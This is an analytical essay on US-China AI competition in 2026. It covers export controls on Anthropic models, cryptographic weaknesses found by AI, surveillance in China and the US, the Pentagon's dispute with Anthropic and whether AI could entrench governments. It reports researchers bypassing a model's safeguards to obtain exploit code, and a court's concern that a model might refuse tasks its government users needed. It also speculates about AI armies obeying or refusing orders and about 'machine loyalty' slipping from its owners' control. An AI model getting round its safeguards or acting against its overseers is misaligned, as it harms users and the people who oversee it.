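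This justifies withholding the model for a while from people who might misuse it, but it does not settle which defenders should have had it first or who should choose them. A Brazilian bank needed to protect itself just as much as JPMorganChase did, but an American company chose who got the model first. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually run such work. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest cyber models, in three tiers of access, to security professionals who apply and qualify.

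Withholding a dangerous model would still be sensible if one country had a decisive advantage, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the purpose was protection or control. Two clues would be whether the restrictions ended once defenders had made their repairs and whether foreign defenders received help on the same terms as American ones.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 used the same underlying model but had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it.

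On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The order did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company later added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

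The government never published the letter, but Reuters obtained it and reported that Lutnick was concerned about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

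Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the government had reacted to a minor problem, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. In later tests, it found that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the order kept Canadians and Japanese from using Fable 5 even though China already had a model that could identify those flaws.

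The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government computing power for research and earlier access to its most capable models. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing its international partners' access with the government.

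Lawyers doubted that the order was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that for years the department had not considered remote use of software to be an export. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, which the law firm calls unprecedented. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

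The order was more a clumsy response to a security worry than an attempt to dominate anyone, and it did limited harm because people could use other models in the meantime. But it showed how easily one American official could cut off users in every other country with a private letter. Allied governments whose citizens lost access had no vote and no right of appeal. A country whose hospitals or tax offices ran on such a model would suffer much more.

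### Who heard first about the broken codes

Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses in internet cryptography. In the joint statement announcing them on 5 December 2026, the companies wrote that they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics. In July, Anthropic had openly described milder findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), including an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme, but these put no system in use at risk.

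In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that these conversations had begun in the summer. By his account, the companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they could plausibly break important encryption with enough compute. The government then asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. The NSA has since disputed the report.

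Other countries learned of the problem months later and in vague terms. On 2 December the NSA warned of a "major threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information, while the NSA and two other government offices said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. iFeng's *NSA警告AI企业密码学新发现构成重大威胁 敦促加快后量子密码迁移* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting, notes that neither statement identified the affected systems. Britain was better informed than most countries. The Record reported in December that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

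It is normal to tell a government about a flaw this serious before telling the public, but the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments, some of them American allies. The NSA also kept a flaw in Windows secret for years to use it. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in 2017 the tool helped the WannaCry attack spread through British hospitals. An agency with that history might use a new mathematical weakness before other countries had replaced their codes.

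Any country can adopt the new standards, because the United States has published them. But a spy agency that has already recorded a foreign ministry's encrypted traffic may still be able to read it once the agency knows how to break the old code. The NSA warned in December that America's adversaries were collecting data for this purpose, and nothing prevents the NSA from doing the same.

Chinese state media reacted calmly. Xinhua's *美人工智能企业说将加快向后量子密码迁移* (2026) gave a factual account of the joint statement. The day before the statement, state television had covered a separate set of Anthropic papers in *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障* ("AI cracks 'quantum-resistant codes': how can network security be guaranteed?"; 王, 2026). Those papers describe a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the new American standards. The attack would need a large quantum computer that nobody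 has built. A researcher at Tsinghua University told the broadcaster that the attack posed no practical threat, but that the American standards were less secure than people had supposed. The report also described China's plans for its own standards, with 119 candidate algorithms under public review.

China also has some capability in this field. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a November report in which researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in newer security technologies, 25 of them critical. The two American companies may know something that China does not, but China will probably catch up soon.

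### How Chinese scholars see American dominance

Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, published on China-US Focus, Li (2026) calls the group with access to Mythos "an exclusive AI club" that shuts out most countries. He argues that models able to penetrate finance, energy and defence systems give their owners a near-monopoly, and that China's security would be in grave danger if others could cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. He concludes that China must develop technology it controls.

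American officials draw a similar conclusion about China. Each side cites the other's power as a reason to increase its own.

Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy are less confrontational. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian criticises Washington for treating AI mainly as a race to win and for presenting export controls and technology alliances as matters of national security. She worries that governments will find it harder to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, especially in a crisis. Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 agreement between presidents Biden and Xi to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and thinks other nuclear powers could adopt the same principle.

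Scholars in China can't freely criticise their own government's policy, so their agreement that America is the problem is weak evidence about who is right and better evidence of what Beijing wants Americans to hear. The first danger on Chen's list was AI's threat to China's political system and ideology, including through "political rumors", which suggests that some of the fear of American AI is fear for the Communist Party's hold on power. Many Chinese people might not share that fear, but a cyberattack on a Chinese power grid would hurt them whatever they thought of the Party.

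### Allies who worry about dependence

America's allies worry that it will withdraw something they rely on, or use their reliance to make demands, though they rarely expect it to attack them. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing wartime intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. The US Treasury has also sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, described losing his accounts with American companies and having trouble with European banks.

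In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. Days later Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that great powers were using economic ties as weapons, and urged middle-sized countries to act together. Canada has bordered a much stronger country for more than a century, so his warning is more credible than a similar one from Beijing.

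Allies could reduce their dependence by running open-weight models on their own computers, but the best such model in early December 2026 was Chinese, and the chips to run it would probably come from an American company. Japan would find independence especially hard, because it also relies on American nuclear protection.

### What restrains the United States

Defenders of an American advantage reply that the United States has restraints China lacks, and that these would prevent the worst abuses. Several of these restraints work now, but they depend to different degrees on other countries' power.

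Allies can refuse to cooperate. When Trump made his threats over Greenland, European governments discussed retaliation, stock markets fell, and he dropped the tariffs after four days. Spain refused to let American aircraft use its bases to attack Iran, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with it. Such refusals matter because the United States needs foreign bases and markets. As with Ikenberry's post-war examples, a decisive advantage would reduce that need, for instance through long-range autonomous weapons that could operate without Spanish airfields.

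Elections give foreigners some protection, because American voters can tire of wars and replace the presidents who start them. Barack Obama won in 2008 partly by opposing the Iraq war, and he banned the torture of prisoners soon after taking office. But a new president can also break promises that foreigners relied on, as happened with the Iran nuclear agreement. Congress may also let a war continue, as it did in early March 2026, when both houses voted down measures to stop the Iran war. Voters care most about their own soldiers. The political scientist John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American casualties rose. Wars fought by machines would cause few American casualties, so this pressure would weaken even if elections remained free.

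American courts sometimes rule against the president in ways that help foreigners. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, but he announced new ones under a different law the same day. Courts are far more reluctant to judge military action. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to chemical weapons, on evidence that many experts later doubted. The owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the attack had been justified, because it considered that a political question. Even if a decisive AI advantage left American courts unchanged, they would give people like the factory's owners no more protection from American attacks than they do now.

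A free press makes abuses harder to hide. Reuters published the contents of Lutnick's secret letter within three days, and reporters revealed the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2004. But journalists usually need an inside source. A soldier gave investigators the Abu Ghraib photographs, and fewer people would be able to expose such abuses if AI systems replaced most guards and analysts. Exposure also works partly by embarrassing the government in front of voters and allies, and a government with a decisive advantage could more easily ignore its allies.

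The United States has also shown restraint when others could not stop it, as it did during its nuclear monopoly. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept a large American naval base at Subic Bay. The United States could have stayed by force, but it left the next year. It has not fought a war against Canada since 1815. This record is good evidence against the claim that the United States would conquer every country it could. Some of this restraint came from the money and lives that occupation would have taken and from the value of a good reputation. A decisive advantage would weaken both of these reasons. The rest came from the beliefs of American leaders and voters about what their country should do. Those beliefs could survive any change in the balance of power, but people in other countries would have no way to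 make the United States act on them.

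## AI surveillance in both countries

Governments use armies and sanctions mostly against other countries, but they can use surveillance against anyone, including their own citizens. People who fear a Chinese advantage point out that China's government already watches its population with few legal limits. Those who fear an American advantage note that the legal limits on some US agencies date from before AI could read everything they collect. Both groups assume, largely correctly, that AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper.

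### What AI adds at each step

To watch people, a state must first collect data about them from cameras, phones, payments and internet traffic. AI makes this data searchable by transcribing calls and recognising faces and number plates. The state must then link the records, so that a face on a street camera, a phone number and a bank account all lead to one named person. Software has linked records for decades, but AI is better at matching misspelt names and blurred pictures.

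Language models make the most difference to the next step, which is reading and ranking what the state has collected. Older systems searched for keywords, which people learned to avoid. Chinese internet users, for example, wrote "May 35th" when they meant 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A language model can usually work out what such a phrase means from context. It can also summarise a month of someone's messages or rank a million people by how hostile they seem to the government.

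A model can then estimate who is likely to join a protest or leave the country, though such predictions are often wrong. Officials, or the software itself, can act on these predictions by sending police to a person's home, canceling a train ticket or warning an employer.

Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers for surveillance, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million, but it still could not listen to most of what people said.

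### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Suppose a state can already capture 7,500 words a day from each person, in messages, posts and transcribed calls. That is about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to price their models. A human analyst reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour per person and could cover 16 people in an eight-hour day. Assume the analyst earns $15,000 a year and never takes a day off.

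A model could also read the same words and write a 100-token note on each person every day. In late 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, a strong one. Newer models are more capable for the same price, so these figures probably overstate the cost today.

| Who reads | Cost per person per year | Cost for 1.4 billion people |
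|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | $940 | $1.3 trillion |
| Strong model | $19 | $27 billion |
| Small model | $0.38 | $530 million |
| Small model, with a strong model rereading the most suspicious 1% | $0.57 | $800 million |

Having people read the data would require 87.5 million analysts, which no state could afford. Using the small model would be about 2,500 times cheaper. China's central and local governments together spend roughly $200 billion a year on public security, and the model would cost less than 0.3% of that. These figures exclude the cost of collecting, transcribing and storing the data, which could easily exceed the cost of reading it.

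False alarms would add to the cost. Suppose one person in 10,000 is organising protests, and the model flags 99% of the organisers but also 1% of everyone else. In a population of 1.4 billion, it would flag about 139,000 organisers and 14 million other people, so about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong. A government that wanted to avoid punishing innocent people would need many investigators to check the flags, though one that didn't care could skip the checks.

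### Xinjiang

China has already run a system of this kind in Xinjiang, a north-western region of about 25 million people that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used to feed a central database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Officers entered details ranging from blood type to the colour of a person's car. The software flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity, stopped using a smartphone or avoided using their front door.

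Leaked police documents show that in one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the government called education and training, and criminally detained another 706. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million or more people at their peak.

Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that police in Ürümqi, the regional capital, had also checked 1.2 million phones over nine months against a list of 50,000 files they considered extremist. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, and more than half of the matching files were ordinary religious material.

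The Chinese government says that the camps were vocational centres, that it was fighting terrorism after attacks killed dozens of people in 2013 and 2014, and that everyone had left by the end of 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

Anthropic writes that technology enabled repression in Xinjiang "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". That is only partly right, because the campaign also used enormous numbers of people. Officials staffed checkpoints every few hundred metres in some cities, and the government sent more than a million of them to stay in Uyghur homes and report on the families. Xinjiang shows that the Communist Party will pay for total surveillance of a group it distrusts. Cheap AI could let it watch everyone else as closely without using many more officials.

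### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local governments across China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They used records of 9,267 instances of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area.

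The effect of facial recognition on later protests was harder to measure, because governments buy the most equipment where they expect the most unrest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

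This is the best evidence that AI surveillance suppresses protest, but the records of unrest came from news reports. If the places with more cameras also had stricter censorship, protests there might have gone unreported. Governments may also have hired more police when they bought the software, in which case the extra police would account for some of the effect attributed to the cameras.

Beraja and colleagues found that the companies that won these contracts also developed more new products for both the government and commercial customers, and about 49% more software overall in the two years after a contract. Police contracts gave them money and, often, access to vast amounts of government video for training their systems.

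### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a Chinese language model meant to find politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and a comment on Taiwan that used an old idiom about monkeys scattering when the tree falls. A keyword filter would probably miss the idiom. TechCrunch could not establish who built the dataset, but the data referred to "public opinion work", a Chinese Communist Party term for censorship and propaganda.

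OpenAI has found Chinese officials, or people who appeared to work for them, using ChatGPT. In October 2025 it reported that one user asked for help planning a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert online operations against the government's critics, including critics abroad. These cases show that Chinese officials want to use language models for this work, but they don't show that the warning model was ever built. OpenAI also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it may have an interest in publicizing such cases.

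### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a judge's warrant before searching a person's home or private papers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police also need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company.

Foreigners abroad have no such protection. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let intelligence agencies collect their communications from American companies without individual warrants. The agencies had about 292,000 targets in 2024. They also collect the messages of Americans who write to those targets, and the FBI can usually search that material for an American's name without a warrant.

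Agencies can also buy data. Phone apps and advertisers record where people go, and brokers sell the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant for location data it had bought, and the NSA has confirmed buying records of Americans' internet use. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban such purchases without a warrant, but the Senate did not pass it.

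An agency that had to rely on human analysts could buy location records for 100 million phones but examine only a few of them. With AI, the agency could examine them all without any new legal power.

### AI in immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, has gone furthest in using these tools inside the United States. In April 2025 it gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps it choose whom to deport and track who has left. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and provides a file on each person, with a score for how likely their address is to be correct. Some of the addresses came from the government's health department. ICE has also bought Webloc, a tool that searches commercial location data from hundreds of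 millions of phones.

ICE officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and compare their faces with about 200 million government images. According to Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, ICE officials said that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. 404 Media reported that in one case the app gave two different names for the same woman.

In 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. That September, federal judge William Young ruled that the administration's policy of arresting and deporting non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

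### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, fought openly over limits on AI surveillance. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

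Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In his February *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he supported using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (quoted in Common Dreams). As an example of the problem, he noted that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

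The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use AI. A spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception.

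The Pentagon and Anthropic could both be sincere, because they meant different things by "surveillance". If the Pentagon bought location data on every American and had AI search it, that might well be legal, so "all lawful uses" would permit it, but Anthropic's terms would not. The Pentagon had good reason to object to an unelected company writing its rules. But Congress has not updated the law, and Anthropic was free to decline to sell.

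### The government's measures and the courts

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that these measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

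On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing. She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The company could not see, change or shut down the models once the Pentagon had them. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

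The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already blocked some government users' requests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk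 Label*.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but it can't make them stop all other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier injunction was also still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

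Lin was more persuasive about the breadth of the punishment, since a ban on all business with military contractors has little to do with protecting military software. Katsas had a reasonable point about the software, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could build in a refusal without access to the version already in use.

Anthropic's terms were weak protection against surveillance. They covered only Americans, and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the terms. One company's refusal to allow surveillance also achieves little if its competitors allow it.

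### Limits, remedies, scale and targets

Chinese law limits companies much more than it limits the police. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces, and he won. No Chinese court is known to have stopped a police surveillance programme. A Chinese AI company would also find it very hard to do what Anthropic did, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

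Americans can sue their government and sometimes win. In November 2025, for example, a federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayers' addresses with ICE. But people can rarely challenge surveillance they can't prove. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Oversight inside the government has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump fired three members of the board that reviews surveillance for its effects on privacy, which left it with too few members to work properly.

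China's surveillance operates on a far larger scale and leads to worse treatment. ICE held about 70,000 people in January 2026, while Xinjiang's camps held a million or more at their peak. Most of ICE's detainees could at least argue their case before an immigration judge. In Xinjiang, ordinary religious practice was enough to make a person a suspect.

Both governments have used their most intrusive surveillance tools on people with little political power, namely Uyghurs in China and non-citizens in the United States. Such tools can later be used on other groups. In January 2026, a federal immigration agent in Maine told a woman filming him that she would be put in a database as a "domestic terrorist". The Department of Homeland Security denied that any such database existed.

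People in China therefore have much more to fear from their own government's surveillance than Americans do at present. The difference is smaller for a Brazilian or a Kenyan, because neither Chinese nor American law gives foreigners abroad much protection from surveillance.

### Whether a lead spreads surveillance abroad

Anthropic claims that Chinese exports have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and that a Chinese lead in AI would make this much worse. The legal scholar Christopher Yoo and his co-author Alex Mueller, whom Jeffrey Ding quotes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, doubt a similar claim about internet infrastructure. Americans hoped the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and it did not. Yoo and Mueller argue that Chinese technology should be equally unable to make a government repressive if that government has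 not "already embraced authoritarianism".

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists who studied unrest in China, covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 201 deals for facial recognition and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy from China, especially in years when they had unrest, but they showed no such preference for American AI. Their political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchases.

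This evidence fits Yoo and Mueller's argument better than it may seem to. A government that buys cameras during a wave of protests probably already wanted to suppress them, and its institutions might have declined even without the cameras. Advanced democracies also use AI surveillance. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found it in 51% of them, compared with 37% of closed autocracies.

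But their objection covers only governments that are not already authoritarian. It doesn't address whether exports make existing autocrats more effective, as Anthropic claims past exports have. In Uganda, whose president has ruled since 1986, police used a Huawei camera network to find people who had joined opposition protests in November 2020. The cameras made protest more dangerous in a country that was already authoritarian. Weak democracies are a harder case, because an elected leader tempted to spy on opponents might do it only if the tools were cheap.

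Even so, a national lead in AI has little to do with which countries export surveillance technology. China became the largest exporter of facial recognition while it was behind the United States in AI overall, partly because its own police bought so much of it. The Israeli company NSO sold its Pegasus phone spyware to dozens of governments, though Israel is not ahead of the United States or China in AI. American companies have supplied repressive governments as well. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that they had provided much of the technology behind China's police surveillance, including in Xinjiang. If the United States wants less surveillance abroad, controlling what its companies sell may help more than staying ahead of China.

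### Whether surveillance at home needs a lead

A government doesn't need better AI than its rival has to watch its own people. China built the Xinjiang system before modern chatbots existed. In the example of 1.4 billion people, a model would have to read 14 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, reported in December 2025 that its models were processing more than 50 trillion a day. American chip controls could make such a system more expensive or slower to build, especially if it had to analyse video, but they are unlikely to prevent it.

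An American lead would therefore do little by itself to protect people in China from surveillance, and a Chinese lead would do little to expose Americans to surveillance by their own government. Surveillance of Americans depends much more on Congress, the courts and what agencies choose to buy. The findings on Chinese contractors even suggest the reverse effect, that police surveillance can help a country's AI industry advance.

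Better AI matters more for spying on people abroad, because a government has to break into systems it does not control. A decisive advantage would also weaken two outside limits on surveillance at home. Other countries can punish a government for it, as the United States did in 2019 when it restricted exports to Chinese companies involved in surveillance in Xinjiang, and they can shelter people who escape or expose it. Uyghur exiles in Germany can describe the camps because China can't force Germany to return them. Edward Snowden, who revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, has avoided prosecution because Russia refuses to hand him over. A government with a decisive advantage could force either country to give such people up.

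## Whether AI could make a government impossible to remove

A ruler, party or government is entrenched when elections, revolt, defection and succession can no longer remove it. Even a government that reads all its citizens' messages can lose an election or be overthrown by its own generals. The fear is that AI could make both impossible.

A government can be repressive without being entrenched. Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania was among the most repressive countries in Europe, yet he fell within a week of the first protests in December 1989. A government can also rule for a long time without being entrenched. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party has governed for most of the years since 1955, but voters voted it out in 2009 and could do so again.

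An entrenched government might be fairly mild. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that leaders certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor speech or torture dissidents. But people who disliked such a government could do nothing about it.

AI clearly helps with repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices and obscures who is responsible for them, but does not create them. Whether AI could also entrench a government depends on what has removed governments in the past.

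### What has ended governments

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) identifies more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so a new leader under the same rules does not count as a new regime. Regimes ended most often through coups or changes guided by the people in power, as when an elected president seizes dictatorial powers. Slow economic growth made breakdown more likely, and poor countries were especially prone to popular uprisings.

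In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted dictators instead of regimes. He found that 303 lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, uprisings 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write in *The Foreign Policy Essay* that coups have since become less common and revolts more common. One reason is that military regimes, which made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, later made up less than 10%. But even a popular revolt usually succeeds only if soldiers don't fire on the protesters.

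| What has ended governments | Example | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Defection | Romania, 1989: the army joined the protesters | Machines replace people who might change sides |
| Revolt | Iran, 1979: strikes by oil workers helped bring down the Shah | Police find organisers early, and strikes matter less if machines do the work |
| Succession | Spain, 1975: Franco's chosen heir helped replace his system with democracy | AI goes on applying a dead ruler's instructions |
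| Economic failure | Indonesia, 1998: Suharto resigned during a financial crisis | AI produces enough wealth to pay for loyalty |
| Foreign pressure | Uganda, 1979: Tanzanian troops drove out Idi Amin | A decisive advantage leaves no foreign state able to interfere |

The entry on economic failure is the least certain. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make autocrats' decisions worse, because it would be trained on censored and distorted information. For example, if officials are afraid to report a bad harvest, a model trained on their reports will not give the dictator accurate information about it.

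### People who can refuse

Rulers have always needed many people to enforce their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains governments. If a government angers its soldiers and police too much, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, such as an order to shoot at a crowd. The paper argues that automating the security forces would weaken both restraints.

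In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry joined a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

One officer's refusal is often not enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops in. The troops killed hundreds of people at least.

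Suppose a crackdown requires all of 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that the crackdown goes ahead is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI allows two commanders to do the same job, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. Real commanders watch one another, so they tend to obey or refuse together, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer chances to be refused.

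Copies of a single AI model would be an extreme case of this. They would have had the same training, so they would probably all obey or all refuse. The people who trained the model would have made that choice in advance, whereas human soldiers could make it when the order came. If the developers had trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, a whole army of drones might refuse at once, which no human army is likely to do. If they had trained it to obey the president or the Party in everything, the army would have no equivalent of Xu or the Alpha officers.

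Machines can't yet search a house or guard a prison without human help, so automating most police work is still a long way off. Even drone units need mechanics and suppliers. But a ruler would not have to replace everyone. An automated force under the ruler's control around the capital might be enough to deter the remaining soldiers from rebelling.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It says "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because autonomous systems may develop in ways their owners can't predict or punish. It also predicts that automation will leave many people out of work and angry at the government.

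The point about loyalty is serious, but if it is right, the ruler could lose power to the AI rather than to the public. The point about unemployment is weaker. People without jobs have more reason to protest, but they can't go on strike, and strikes did much to bring down the Shah.

### What a decisive advantage adds

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of Svolik's 303 dictators, but foreigners also affect governments indirectly. Sanctions helped persuade South Africa's white government to negotiate an end to apartheid, and exiles have often organised opposition from abroad. A government with a decisive advantage could prevent both. It would also lose one of the main reasons to govern competently, because it could make terrible mistakes without a rival exploiting them.

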